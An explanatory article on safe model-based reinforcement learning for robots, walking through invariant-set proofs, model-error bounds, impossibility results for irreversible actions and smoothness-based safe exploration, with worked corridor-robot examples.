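# Generalisation in safe model-based reinforcement learning, and why proofs of safety stop short of it

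## What a safety proof in model-based reinforcement learning covers

Safe model-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards, and uses a model to avoid harmful situations. The model, which may be learned or given, describes how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions. Researchers in control theory and machine learning have developed these methods mainly for robots, vehicles and industrial plant, where one bad action can break the machine or hurt someone. Some methods come with a guarantee, which is a theorem that, if certain premises hold, harm is impossible or has at most a stated probability.

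A safety guarantee holds only when its premises do. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) observe in their review of the field, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Data can support some of those premises, but an agent has data only about situations it has already met, and a working robot keeps meeting new ones. Most of the difficulty with these proofs lies in generalisation, which means drawing conclusions about new situations from data on old ones.

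### States, actions and models

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along an office corridor with a staircase leading down at the far end. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, here with two numbers, the distance to the top stair in floor tiles and the speed in tiles per time step. An action is a choice open to the robot: slow down by one, hold its speed, or speed up by one. The robot then rolls forward by its new speed. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An unsafe state is one in which the harm is already happening, such as when the robot is over the edge. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses Frozen Lake for its experiments, a small grid world in which the unsafe states are the holes in the ice.

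The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if a heavy parcel lengthens the robot's braking distance, the state must include the parcel's weight.

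Model-free methods learn without estimating P. The agent tries actions, records the rewards and adjusts its policy directly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on learning for physical systems, describes the model-free methods best suited to control as needing extremely large amounts of data and having no safety guarantee of their own. Exploration often includes deliberately random actions, so a robot that learns this way may well fall down stairs before it learns to avoid them. A model-based agent estimates P from recorded transitions, then uses the estimate to generate simulated practice or to look ahead before it acts. This is usually done to save data, but it can also help with safety, because the agent can predict that an action would lead to a fall before trying it.

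The two approaches can also be combined. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods in which the agent learns its policy without a model while a separate safety check relies on one. The proofs below work the same way in either arrangement, because they depend on the model and not on how the agent learned its policy.

### Three promises

The strongest guarantee is that harm never happens, whatever the environment does within stated limits. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for this guarantee. It requires a model whose predictions include everything the real system can do that affects safety, and they consider the approach inapplicable where no such model exists. In practice, engineers often weaken the guarantee, for example by proving only "legal" safety, which excludes harm that others make unavoidable. Under that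 definition, a passer-by kicking a robot down the stairs does not violate the guarantee.

A weaker guarantee allows harm with probability at most δ. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the problem as maximising reward while keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps at or below δ. This formulation can be used even when no policy is certain to be safe. It matters whether δ applies to a whole run or to one step. The probabilistic level in Brunke and colleagues' review bounds the chance of violating each constraint at each time step, and these small chances add up over a run. A robot with an independent 0.1% chance of falling at every step has about a 63% chance of falling at least once in a thousand steps.

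The third promise concerns an average. In a constrained Markov decision process each step carries a safety cost c as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total within a budget d:

E[ Σ c(sₖ, aₖ) ] ≤ d

Suppose each step with a wheel over the top stair counts as one unit of harm, and the limit is an average of half a unit per trip. A policy that puts a wheel over the edge for one step on every second trip meets this limit, and so does a policy that does it for fifty steps on one trip in a hundred. Both average 0.5 units per trip, but the first causes harm on 50% of trips and the second on 1%.

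Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with a suitable cost, meeting the budget implies a bound on the probability of harm, but the two requirements are not equivalent. If each harmful step has a cost of one and the budget is δ, the probability of harm is at most δ, because the average number of harmful steps is never smaller than the probability of having any. The formula is a more reliable guide than the label to which requirement a paper uses, since *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration* applies the name "constrained Markov decision process" to its probability bound.

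### The proof by induction

An agent that is unharmed now may already be unable to avoid harm. If the robot is three tiles from the top stair at a speed of three, it has not fallen, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it rolls two tiles, then one, and reaches the edge. Schoellig and colleagues give this as the reason safety proofs use invariant sets. From here on, a safe set means a set of states that are not harmful and from which the agent can always stay inside the set.

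In the corridor, d is the distance in tiles and v is the robot's speed. Full braking carries the robot a further (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 tiles, so the safe set S contains every state with d > v(v − 1)/2. The robot needs at least two tiles at speed two and at least four at speed three.

1. The robot starts in S.
2. In every state of S at least one action is permitted, and every permitted action leads to another state of S.
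3. So if the robot is in S at one time step it is in S at the next, and by induction it is in S at all of them. No state in S is harmful, so the robot never comes to harm.

The second line matters most. Braking changes the state from (d, v) to (d − v + 1, v − 1), and a line of algebra confirms that the new state satisfies the formula whenever the old one did, so there is always a permitted action. The rule forbids speeding up from two to three at a distance of six tiles, because that takes the robot to three tiles at speed three, where it has not yet fallen but can no longer avoid falling. A check that looks only one step ahead for a fall would allow the action. Anisimov and colleagues' labelling of state-action pairs is a one-step check of this kind, and it protects an agent only where every harmless state offers a further harmless action. Krasowski and colleagues instead count an action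 as verified only if every state it can lead to is safe and has a verified action of its own. A component that enforces such a rule while the agent runs is called a safety filter.

Data enters at the second line. The designer supplies the list of harmful states and a safe place to start, and the induction itself is pure logic. But "every permitted action leads to another state of S" is a claim about floors, wheels and brakes, and the agent has only its model to go on. In the best-known proof of this type, by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, the claim rests on an error bound:

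‖f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)‖ ≤ βₙ σₙ(x, u)

Here f gives the true next state after action u in state x, μₙ is the model's prediction after n measurements, σₙ is the model's estimate of its uncertainty, and βₙ is a scaling factor. The agent treats every next state inside the error band as possible and accepts an action only if all of them pass the safety test. Berkenkamp and colleagues test whether a Lyapunov function, a chosen function of the state, decreases at every step, which keeps the agent inside a region and draws it towards a target. In their simulation, a neural-network policy improved at balancing an inverted pendulum without letting it fall.

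The error band reduces how much of the floor the robot can use. Suppose the model can be wrong by one tile. If the robot brakes four tiles from the stairs at speed three, it should end up two tiles away at speed two, which is inside S. With a one-tile overshoot, it ends up one tile away at speed two, which is outside S. No other action does better, so the starting state drops out of S, and S has to shrink until the second line holds again. More measurements narrow the band and let the robot use more of the floor.

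Berkenkamp and colleagues require the bound on the model's error to hold for all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent has measurements only from states it has visited, so extending the bound to all states and actions requires an assumption. Theirs is about smoothness, and they write that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions. The induction in the safety proof therefore covers only the states and actions for which data or an assumption bounds the model's error.

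When the environment is random, a set that the agent can never leave may not exist. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore look for a set from which some policy keeps the agent inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They estimate it from recorded transitions, given a known list of features in which the transition probabilities are linear. A second probability, η, is the confidence that the estimate errs only on the cautious side. Because ε concerns randomness while the agent is running and η concerns randomness in the recorded data, a claim of "99% safe" could refer to either. Berkenkamp and colleagues' environment has no randomness, so their δ is entirely the chance that the model's error bounds are wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues' basic guarantee applies to a set fixed in advance,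 so they warn that a set found by searching the same data needs a separate certificate.

### What a clean record establishes

The simplest case is one action in one state. A robot brakes n times from the same spot at the same speed and never falls. Let p be the unknown chance of a fall on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of no falls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred tries without a fall therefore give an upper bound of about 1%, and three thousand give about 0.1%. With n = 0, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every p, so the data can't rule out even a certain fall.

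Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a case from radiology. An established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients, and a new one has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Lowering the bound to the old agent's risk would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

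Prior knowledge can tighten the bound. Winkler and colleagues calculate that if an analyst starts from the old agent's risk and is 95% confident that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, the 167 clean cases lower that limit to 0.11%. Before the first patient, the 0.75% limit rested entirely on assumption. Similarly, someone may have good reason to think a corner of the corridor is harmless before the robot has ever entered it, but that reason cannot come from the robot's record there.

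Applying the rule to each state separately also takes many tries. A corridor of fifty tiles with four speeds and three actions has 600 combinations, and a 1% bound on each would take 180,000 tries in total, with the robot falling down the stairs in some of them. Outside toy examples, position and speed vary continuously, so the robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, and pooling tries from neighbouring positions already involves some generalisation.

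### Four meanings of generalisation

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for several different problems, and a method that deals with one may not help with another. The narrowest problem is generalising to unvisited states of the same environment. For example, a robot that has driven most of a corridor must judge whether the last two metres before the stairs are safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues face this problem when they enlarge their safe set, because each enlargement adds states that the agent has not visited and that may be dangerous.

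A wider problem is how the robot handles new environments of the same kind. It has practised on twenty floors, picked at random from a large stock of buildings, and now works on a twenty-first from the same stock. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual test, a set of video games called Procgen. The agent trains on 200 generated levels and then plays levels from the full range. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training in the new environment.

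Conditions unlike those in training are harder still. The offices from which the training floors were drawn had straight stairs and dry carpet, but the robot now meets an escalator, or a wet stone floor on which its brakes slip. This is called distribution shift. Choosing the training floors at random doesn't help here, because the new floor doesn't come from the same set of offices. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) says that generalising to new conditions from a few training environments is impossible without enough structure and prior information, and notes that safety can also rule out the obvious remedy of letting the agent keep learning after deployment.

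Last, the agent may carry over the wrong idea of success or harm. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, ran to the end and mostly ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds to the definition of this failure that the system must still be capable of the intended task, which separates a wrong goal from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned without a model, and the coin was a reward, not a hazard, so the experiment applies to learned ideas of harm only by analogy.

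Suppose that every staircase in training had yellow tape along its top step, and the robot learned to treat the tape as the danger. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when an agent plans with a biased notion of reward, a more accurate model of transitions can make matters worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently. Induction over a safe set does not prevent this, since the proof takes the list of harmful states as given. If that list contains yellow tape instead of the drop, the robot can satisfy every condition of the proof and still fall down an unmarked staircase.

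## Why the proof stops at states the agent has not seen

*LQPR*, a draft posted in November 2023, describes an algorithm for safe model-based reinforcement learning called the Linear-Quadratic-Program-Regulator. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. Its author presents it as theoretical foundations for the subject, with "PAC-style" bounds on the system's behaviour. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, what the agent has learned is within ε of the truth. The author leaves out generalisation, saying that it seems to need significant extensions that have not yet been designed.

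The draft has had little influence, and one of the two posts announcing it drew no comments. Its author proposed experiments in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, and predicted the results, but had not had time to run them. The author's admission of the gap in the proof is still useful, because papers with far more developed proofs have the same gap, usually as a technical assumption that a reader can easily miss.

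In ordinary reinforcement learning, a PAC-MDP algorithm may make mistakes, but with probability at least 1 − δ it does more than ε worse than the best policy on only a limited number of steps. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) add the condition that, with the same probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They write that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment cannot have such a guarantee, even for its first step.

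### From model error to harm

A short calculation gives the size of the gap. Call a state and action "covered" if data or an assumption bounds the model's error there, and let ε be the bound. For any event, such as "the robot's next position is past the top stair", the true probability and the predicted one then differ by at most ε. Suppose a plan runs for H steps and has probability p of taking the robot out of the covered states along the way. Then

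| P(harm in reality) − P(harm in the model) | ≤ Hε + p

1. Imagine two robots that start in the same state and follow the same plan. One moves according to the true transition probabilities and the other according to the model.
2. In a covered state the two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε. It is therefore possible to link the robots' random moves so that both make the same move with probability at least 1 − ε.
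3. Over H steps, the chance that the robots separate in a covered state is at most Hε.
4. Outside the covered states nothing limits the model's error, so the worst case is that the robots separate as soon as they get there. This adds at most p.
5. While the robots stay together, either both come to harm or neither does. The two chances of harm can therefore differ by no more than the chance that the robots separate.

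The agent can work out p from its own model, because the two robots are still together when they first leave the covered states.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 and which many proofs about learned models rely on. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) gives the Hε term for runs of fixed length in which every state is covered. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) gives both terms, as δT + εT², where T is the number of steps and δ is the probability of leaving the covered states. This bound is larger by a factor of T because it applies to total reward, and a robot that goes astray early can lose reward on every remaining step. Dividing by T gives δ + εT, which has the same form as the bound on harm.

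For example, a plan might have 100 steps and the model an error of at most 0.0001 per step on the covered states. If the plan never leaves those states, p is 0 and the bound is 100 × 0.0001, or 1%. So when the model predicts no chance of a fall, the true chance is at most 1%. If the plan has a 20% chance of leaving the covered states, the bound rises to 21%. Collecting enough data to make the model ten times more accurate on the covered states lowers the bound only to 20.1%.

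A tighter analysis would not help much with either term. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that adding up the errors overstates them, because probability the model has already misplaced cannot be misplaced again. They replace Hε with 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With an error of 0.01 per step over 100 steps, this gives 63%, while the simple sum gives 100%, which rules nothing out. With an error of 0.0001, it gives 0.995%, barely below the simple sum of 1%. They also construct an example in which the error equals their bound, so no general bound can be smaller. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this result and suggests that progress must come from better ways of training the model.

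An example with two buildings shows why analysis cannot eliminate p. The buildings differ only in a part of the corridor that the robot has never entered, which has an ordinary floor in one building and no floor in the other. The robot's data are the same in both, so any calculation from those data gives the same answer. Yet a plan with a 20% chance of entering that part is harmless in the first building and has a 20% chance of ending in a fall in the second. Only information from outside the robot's data can distinguish the two cases.

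Even ε is hard to establish. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error in the lemma is a maximum over all states and actions, which is hard to achieve or assess in practice, whereas training reduces the average error over the data. The corridor in the earlier example had 600 combinations of position, speed and action. An average error of 0.0001 across them allows an error of 0.06 at a single combination, which could be right beside the stairs.

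### Staying where the data are

An agent can keep p at zero by staying in the covered states, but it may then be unable to do its task. Suppose the robot has data on the first forty tiles of the corridor and must deliver a parcel to an office at tile forty-five. Every plan that delivers the parcel is certain to leave the covered states, so p is 1 and the bound places no limit on the chance of harm.

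Before its first move the robot has no data, so without an assumption every plan has p = 1. This is why Roderick and colleagues give their agent an initial safe set. Such a set is hard to specify in a random environment, because if a wheel can slip and carry the robot one tile too far, that tile must be in the set too.

Accepting a small p on each trip only postpones the problem, because these chances add up over many trips. Training cannot always eliminate unseen states in advance, either. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) notes that encountering every state during training can be infeasible in complex environments.

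Ordinary PAC algorithms make p large on purpose. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, the learner either gives an accurate prediction for a state and action or returns "don't know". The agent then plans as if every "don't know" carried the highest possible reward, which leads it to try those states and actions. This is an efficient way to learn when a mistake loses only a little reward. But a delivery robot that followed the same rule would head for the part of the corridor it knew least about, even if there were stairs there that it could fall down.

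### Where a published guarantee puts the assumption

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) proves a guarantee that in theory applies to every state. The environment has no randomness, and the designer lists the unsafe states. The agent must also avoid "irrecoverable" states, from which every sequence of actions leads to harm, but it has no list of those. The proof assumes that harm follows within a fixed number of steps, H*, of entering an irrecoverable state. For the robot that was three tiles from the stairs at speed three, H* is two. If H* is small, the agent only needs to look a few steps ahead.

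They then turn safety into a matter of reward. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and pays a penalty C at every step. Thomas and colleagues show that the best policy takes only safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H* = 10, any penalty above about 0.106 per step is enough. A larger H* calls for a larger penalty, because the agent can collect rewards for longer before it starts to pay.

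So far the argument uses the true transitions. Thomas and colleagues replace them with a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action. They call the model "calibrated" if the set contains the true next state for every state and action. The agent values each action by the worst outcome in that action's set. They prove that if some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min / (1 − γ), the value of collecting the lowest reward forever, then the action with the highest worst-case value is safe.

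The problem of generalisation arises because a "calibrated" model must predict a set containing the true outcome for every state and every action, including those for which there are no data. One way to meet this requirement is to predict very large sets wherever data are missing. A model that lists every state as a possible outcome is always calibrated, but then the worst outcome of every action is a disaster, no action reaches the required value, and the theorem does not apply. Thomas and colleagues expect something like this in states far from the ones the agent has observed. Predicting small sets there would let the agent act, but it has no data to justify believing that those sets contain the true outcome.

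The working algorithm departs from the theorem here. It uses several neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Nothing guarantees that the true next state is among their predictions. The algorithm also averages over these predictions, because using the worst one proved too cautious. On simulated walking and running robots, it earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than several model-free safe methods. This is good evidence for planning ahead with a model, but some violations remained, and the theorem does not rule them out because it does not cover the algorithm that was tested.

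More recent guarantees also rest on assumptions about states the agent has not seen. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a plan to satisfy the safety constraints in all of a finite set of sampled models, and prove that this is safe with high probability "under regularity conditions". *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves safety by induction, starting from a set assumed to be safe and extending it by assuming a limit on how fast safety can change between neighbouring states. Schiffer and Janson (2026), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a one-dimensional system whose dynamics are unknown but assumed to be linear. This is a very strong assumption about unseen states, because measuring linear dynamics in one region determines them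 everywhere.

### Heaven or Hell

A small example suggests that an agent could not do without such an assumption even if it learned more cleverly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot reverse its choice.

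Suppose two worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The agent has the same information in both worlds, so it chooses the first action with the same probability, q, in each. It ends up in Hell with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, so in at least one of them its chance of Hell is 50% or more. A better learning algorithm makes no difference, because the agent observes nothing useful until after it has chosen.

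A cautious robot can choose neither action if it has a third, such as staying parked, that it knows is harmless. It then avoids Hell indefinitely but never reaches Heaven, which is the same trade-off as keeping p at zero. The robot also needs some basis for knowing that parking is harmless. In an empty corridor it may reasonably assume so, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no action that is so clearly safe.

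### An agent that seldom asks for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a harder result, for an agent that can ask questions. At each of T steps, the agent meets a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it which action to take. Each action y has a probability μ(x, y) of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken over the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

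The agent also has some help from the structure of the problem. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L limits how quickly borrowed advice can lose its value with distance.

Even so, their Theorem 4.1 shows that safety fails in the worst case for any agent that becomes self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks a question falls to zero as T grows. The agent's worst-case regret, which is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own, tends to 1, so the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to suffer one. The result holds even if the situations are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence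 of situations in advance.

The proof constructs an environment in which a little advice does not help much. Suppose there are a million steps, the agent asks 100 questions, and L is 1.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, toss a coin to decide which of two actions is the right one.
2. Let the right action be perfectly safe. Let the wrong one be perfectly safe at the two ends of a section and riskier towards the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The risk changes slowly enough to satisfy local generalisation. At the border between two sections both actions are safe, so the right action in one section gives no clue about the next.
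3. Each question reveals the right action in one section. After 100 questions, at least 9,900 sections are still unknown.
4. In an unknown section the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Each section comes up about 100 times, which makes roughly 495,000 wrong actions in all.
5. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over the whole run these risks add up to about 12.4, which gives the agent a chance of survival of about e^−12.4, or four in a million. The mentor always survives.

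The number of sections must be neither too small nor too large. With very few sections, the agent could ask one question in each and know everything. With as many sections as steps, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues use roughly the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps, which is 10,000 in this example. As the run gets longer, this number grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent knows a shrinking share of the sections while its total risk keeps growing.

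This is an artificial worst case, in which the right action changes at thousands of points along the range and the pattern gets finer the longer the agent runs. Few real tasks look like that. Plaut and colleagues also show that an agent with a mentor can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. The theorem still shows that similarity between neighbouring situations and occasional advice are not enough by themselves to make learning safe.

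A simple mentor policy is not enough by itself either. In another theorem, Plaut and colleagues drop local generalisation and have the mentor take a special action inside a single interval and the other action everywhere else. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. If the interval is one of 10,000 sections, an agent that asks the mentor 100 questions has at most a 1% chance of finding it. An agent that never uses the special action will make a fatal mistake when the hidden section comes up, which is almost certain to happen within a million steps. If it tries the special action at random, it will almost certainly be in the wrong section, which is also fatal.

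### How earlier work escapes

Researchers have proved many positive results about learning in unknown environments, but each proof must rely on an assumption that rules out these examples. Plaut et al. (2025) sort the assumptions by how they rule out Heaven or Hell.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error. In the usual version, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no state can trap it. This is reasonable for a robot that can drive back after a wrong turn, but not for one that could fall down a staircase and break.

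Many other proofs assume resets, meaning that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt, however badly the attempt went. A simulator can do this with almost no effort, which is one reason so much training happens there. In a real building, someone has to repair a damaged robot before it can start again, and a reset can't undo an injury to a person.

Some papers make errors recoverable by changing how the agent is scored. They compare the agent with the best it could still do from its present state, whatever it did to get there. An agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, then gets a perfect score. A proof that uses this kind of scoring can be correct without showing that the agent avoids harm.

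Giving the agent prior knowledge deals with harm more directly. Some authors assume that the agent knows exactly which actions are dangerous. Others give it a policy known to be safe and let it look for improvements, often with resets as well. A known safe policy solves the problem of the first step, since the agent can follow it without relying on its own data. But the agent must depart from that policy to improve, and it cannot learn from the policy alone what will happen when it does.

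Outside help gives the agent information when it needs it. A mentor can tell the robot what to do at tile forty-five before the robot has any experience there. This takes the mentor's time, and Theorem 4.1 shows that an agent cannot in general ask less and less often and remain safe. Plaut and colleagues (2025) prove that it can do so under further assumptions, including local generalisation.

### What a new premise has to supply

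Roderick and colleagues illustrate what is missing with a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. Their agent has a function that pairs each state and action on the high rope with one on the low rope and bounds the difference between their transition probabilities. If the bound is zero, everything the walker learns on the low rope also holds on the high one. If it is small but not zero, the walker can still use the data, with a larger margin of error.

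In the earlier calculation, such a premise would turn uncovered states into covered ones. The plan of 100 steps had a 20% chance of leaving the covered states and a bound of 21%. If a premise limits the model's error in the new states to 0.001 per step, ten times the error elsewhere, and the plan spends at most ten steps there, the bound falls to 90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.001, or 1.9%. The robot has collected no new data, so the whole improvement comes from the premise.

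The premise must therefore set a limit on the error in states where the agent has no data, and the limit must be small enough to leave the agent something useful to do. A limit of 0.1 per step over the same ten steps would give a bound of about 101%, which is no better than having no premise. There must also be some reason to believe the limit before the agent visits those states. If the high rope is slacker than the low one, the calculation still gives 1.9%, and the walker cannot tell from data recorded near the ground that this figure is wrong.

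## Extending safety to nearby states by assuming smoothness

Physical systems usually change gradually, and many safety proofs for learning machines rely on this. If the floor is level under a robot's wheels, it is unlikely to be steep a centimetre further on. A robot that needs three tiles to stop from one speed should need only slightly more from a slightly higher speed. When change is gradual, a measurement in one state limits what can happen in nearby states, including ones the agent has never visited.

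Berkenkamp and colleagues assume smoothness so that their agent can enlarge its safe set. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that if the safety of actions follows no regular pattern, an agent can neither infer which actions are safe nor guarantee safety.

The usual form of the assumption is Lipschitz continuity. A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every pair of states s and s′,

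| g(s) − g(s′) | ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Plaut and colleagues make an assumption of the same form, called local generalisation, about a mentor's advice.

### The expansion rule

Let g(s) measure how safe a state is, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. Suppose the agent has measured state s′ and knows that g(s′) is at least l. For any other state s,

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L ‖s − s′‖ ≥ l − L ‖s − s′‖

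The right-hand side is at least h whenever

‖s − s′‖ ≤ (l − h) / L

One measured state therefore certifies every state within a distance of (l − h)/L.

For example, let g be 1 where the floor is level and 0 where it is just steep enough to tip the robot over. The robot finds that g is at least 0.6 where it stands, and g changes by at most 2 per metre. With h = 0, the radius is 0.6/2, or 0.3 m. The robot can move up to 0.3 m in any direction without tipping over, even onto floor it has never visited.

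At 0.3 m the guaranteed value has fallen to zero, so the robot has to measure again before it goes further. If every measurement gives 0.6, each one certifies another 0.3 m, and a ten-metre corridor takes 34 measurements. Where the floor gets steeper, l falls and the steps get shorter. In the worst case that L allows, g falls by 2 per metre all the way to the tipping point. At x metres before that point, g = 2x, so a measurement there certifies exactly x metres and the robot never certifies a spot beyond the tipping point. If measurement error makes l 0.1 lower than the true value, the certified area ends 5 cm early.

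All of this depends on the value of L the designer supplies. If g can really change by 4 per metre, it may be as low as −0.6 in parts of the 0.3 m circle.

### Getting there and back

The expansion rule alone is enough for tuning a machine, because an engineer can try any certified setting next. A robot, however, has to pass through other states to reach a new one, and it may be unable to leave once it arrives. A planetary rover might roll down a sandy bank onto level ground that satisfies the expansion rule, then be unable to climb back up because the sand is too soft.

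Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore also require that the agent be able to return. Methods of this kind add a state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the current safe set and return through certified states. They prove by induction that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the safe set never grows beyond what perfect measurements would certify from the same starting point. They also show that the set eventually includes everything that measurements accurate to within ε would certify.

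The agent is given in advance where each action leads and only has to learn how safe each place is. This assumption may be reasonable for a slow rover that moves between squares on a map, but it is less so for a delivery robot on a wet floor, which cannot predict how far it will slide.

### Gaussian processes

The expansion rule needs a lower bound l, and real measurements contain noise. Most of this research obtains the bound from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value of a function at a new point from its measured values elsewhere. The designer chooses a kernel, which sets how closely the values at two points should agree. A common choice is

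k(d) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is the length over which agreement fades. At each point the process gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and grows away from them. The agent then uses the confidence band μ ± βσ and treats its lower edge as the guaranteed value.

The calculation is short for one exact measurement y. If the process starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, then at distance d

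μ = k(d) y and σ = √(1 − k(d)²)

With y = 0.6, ℓ = 1 m and β = 2, the lower edge of the band stays above zero up to 0.29 m from the measurement, almost the same radius as before.

The two methods give different results if the robot also measures 0.6 at a spot one metre away. The expansion rule certifies 0.3 m around each spot and leaves a gap of 0.4 m between them, because g could fall as low as −0.4 halfway. The Gaussian process predicts 0.66 at the halfway point, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Its lower edge is 0.31 there and stays above zero across the whole gap, so the robot can cross. This is because the kernel makes a narrow dip between two good measurements improbable. That assumption is stronger than the Lipschitz bound, and the robot has no measurement from the gap to support it.

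The band comes with a guarantee only if β is large enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues use

β = B + 4ω √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here ω is the size of the measurement noise and γ is the most information the measurements could give about the function. The designer sets B in advance as an upper limit on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm roughly measures how much the function varies, on a scale set by the kernel. With B = 2, ω = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 3.5. Even with no noise, β would still be 2, because collecting data does not reduce B.

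### Learning how the machine moves

Berkenkamp and colleagues applied these ideas to a machine whose movements are unknown. Their proof requires a Lyapunov function v to decrease at every step from every state in a region. A continuous region has infinitely many states, so the computer checks a grid of states and assumes smoothness to cover the states in between.

Let τ be the greatest distance from any state in the region to the nearest grid point. The Lyapunov function v differs by at most L_v τ between a state and its nearest grid point. One step later, the values of v differ by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ, because both the starting state and the policy's action are slightly different. Here L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the transitions and the policy. If v decreases by more than the sum of these bounds in one step from every grid point, it decreases from every state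 in the region. With L_v = 1, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 1, the sum is 4τ, so a grid with τ = 0.01 needs a decrease of more than 0.04 at every point.

The agent then takes measurements inside the safe set where its model's predictions are most uncertain. These measurements narrow the confidence band, so more grid points pass the test and the set grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, collecting data this way never takes the system out of the safe region. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as an agent that knew the next value of v to within ε.

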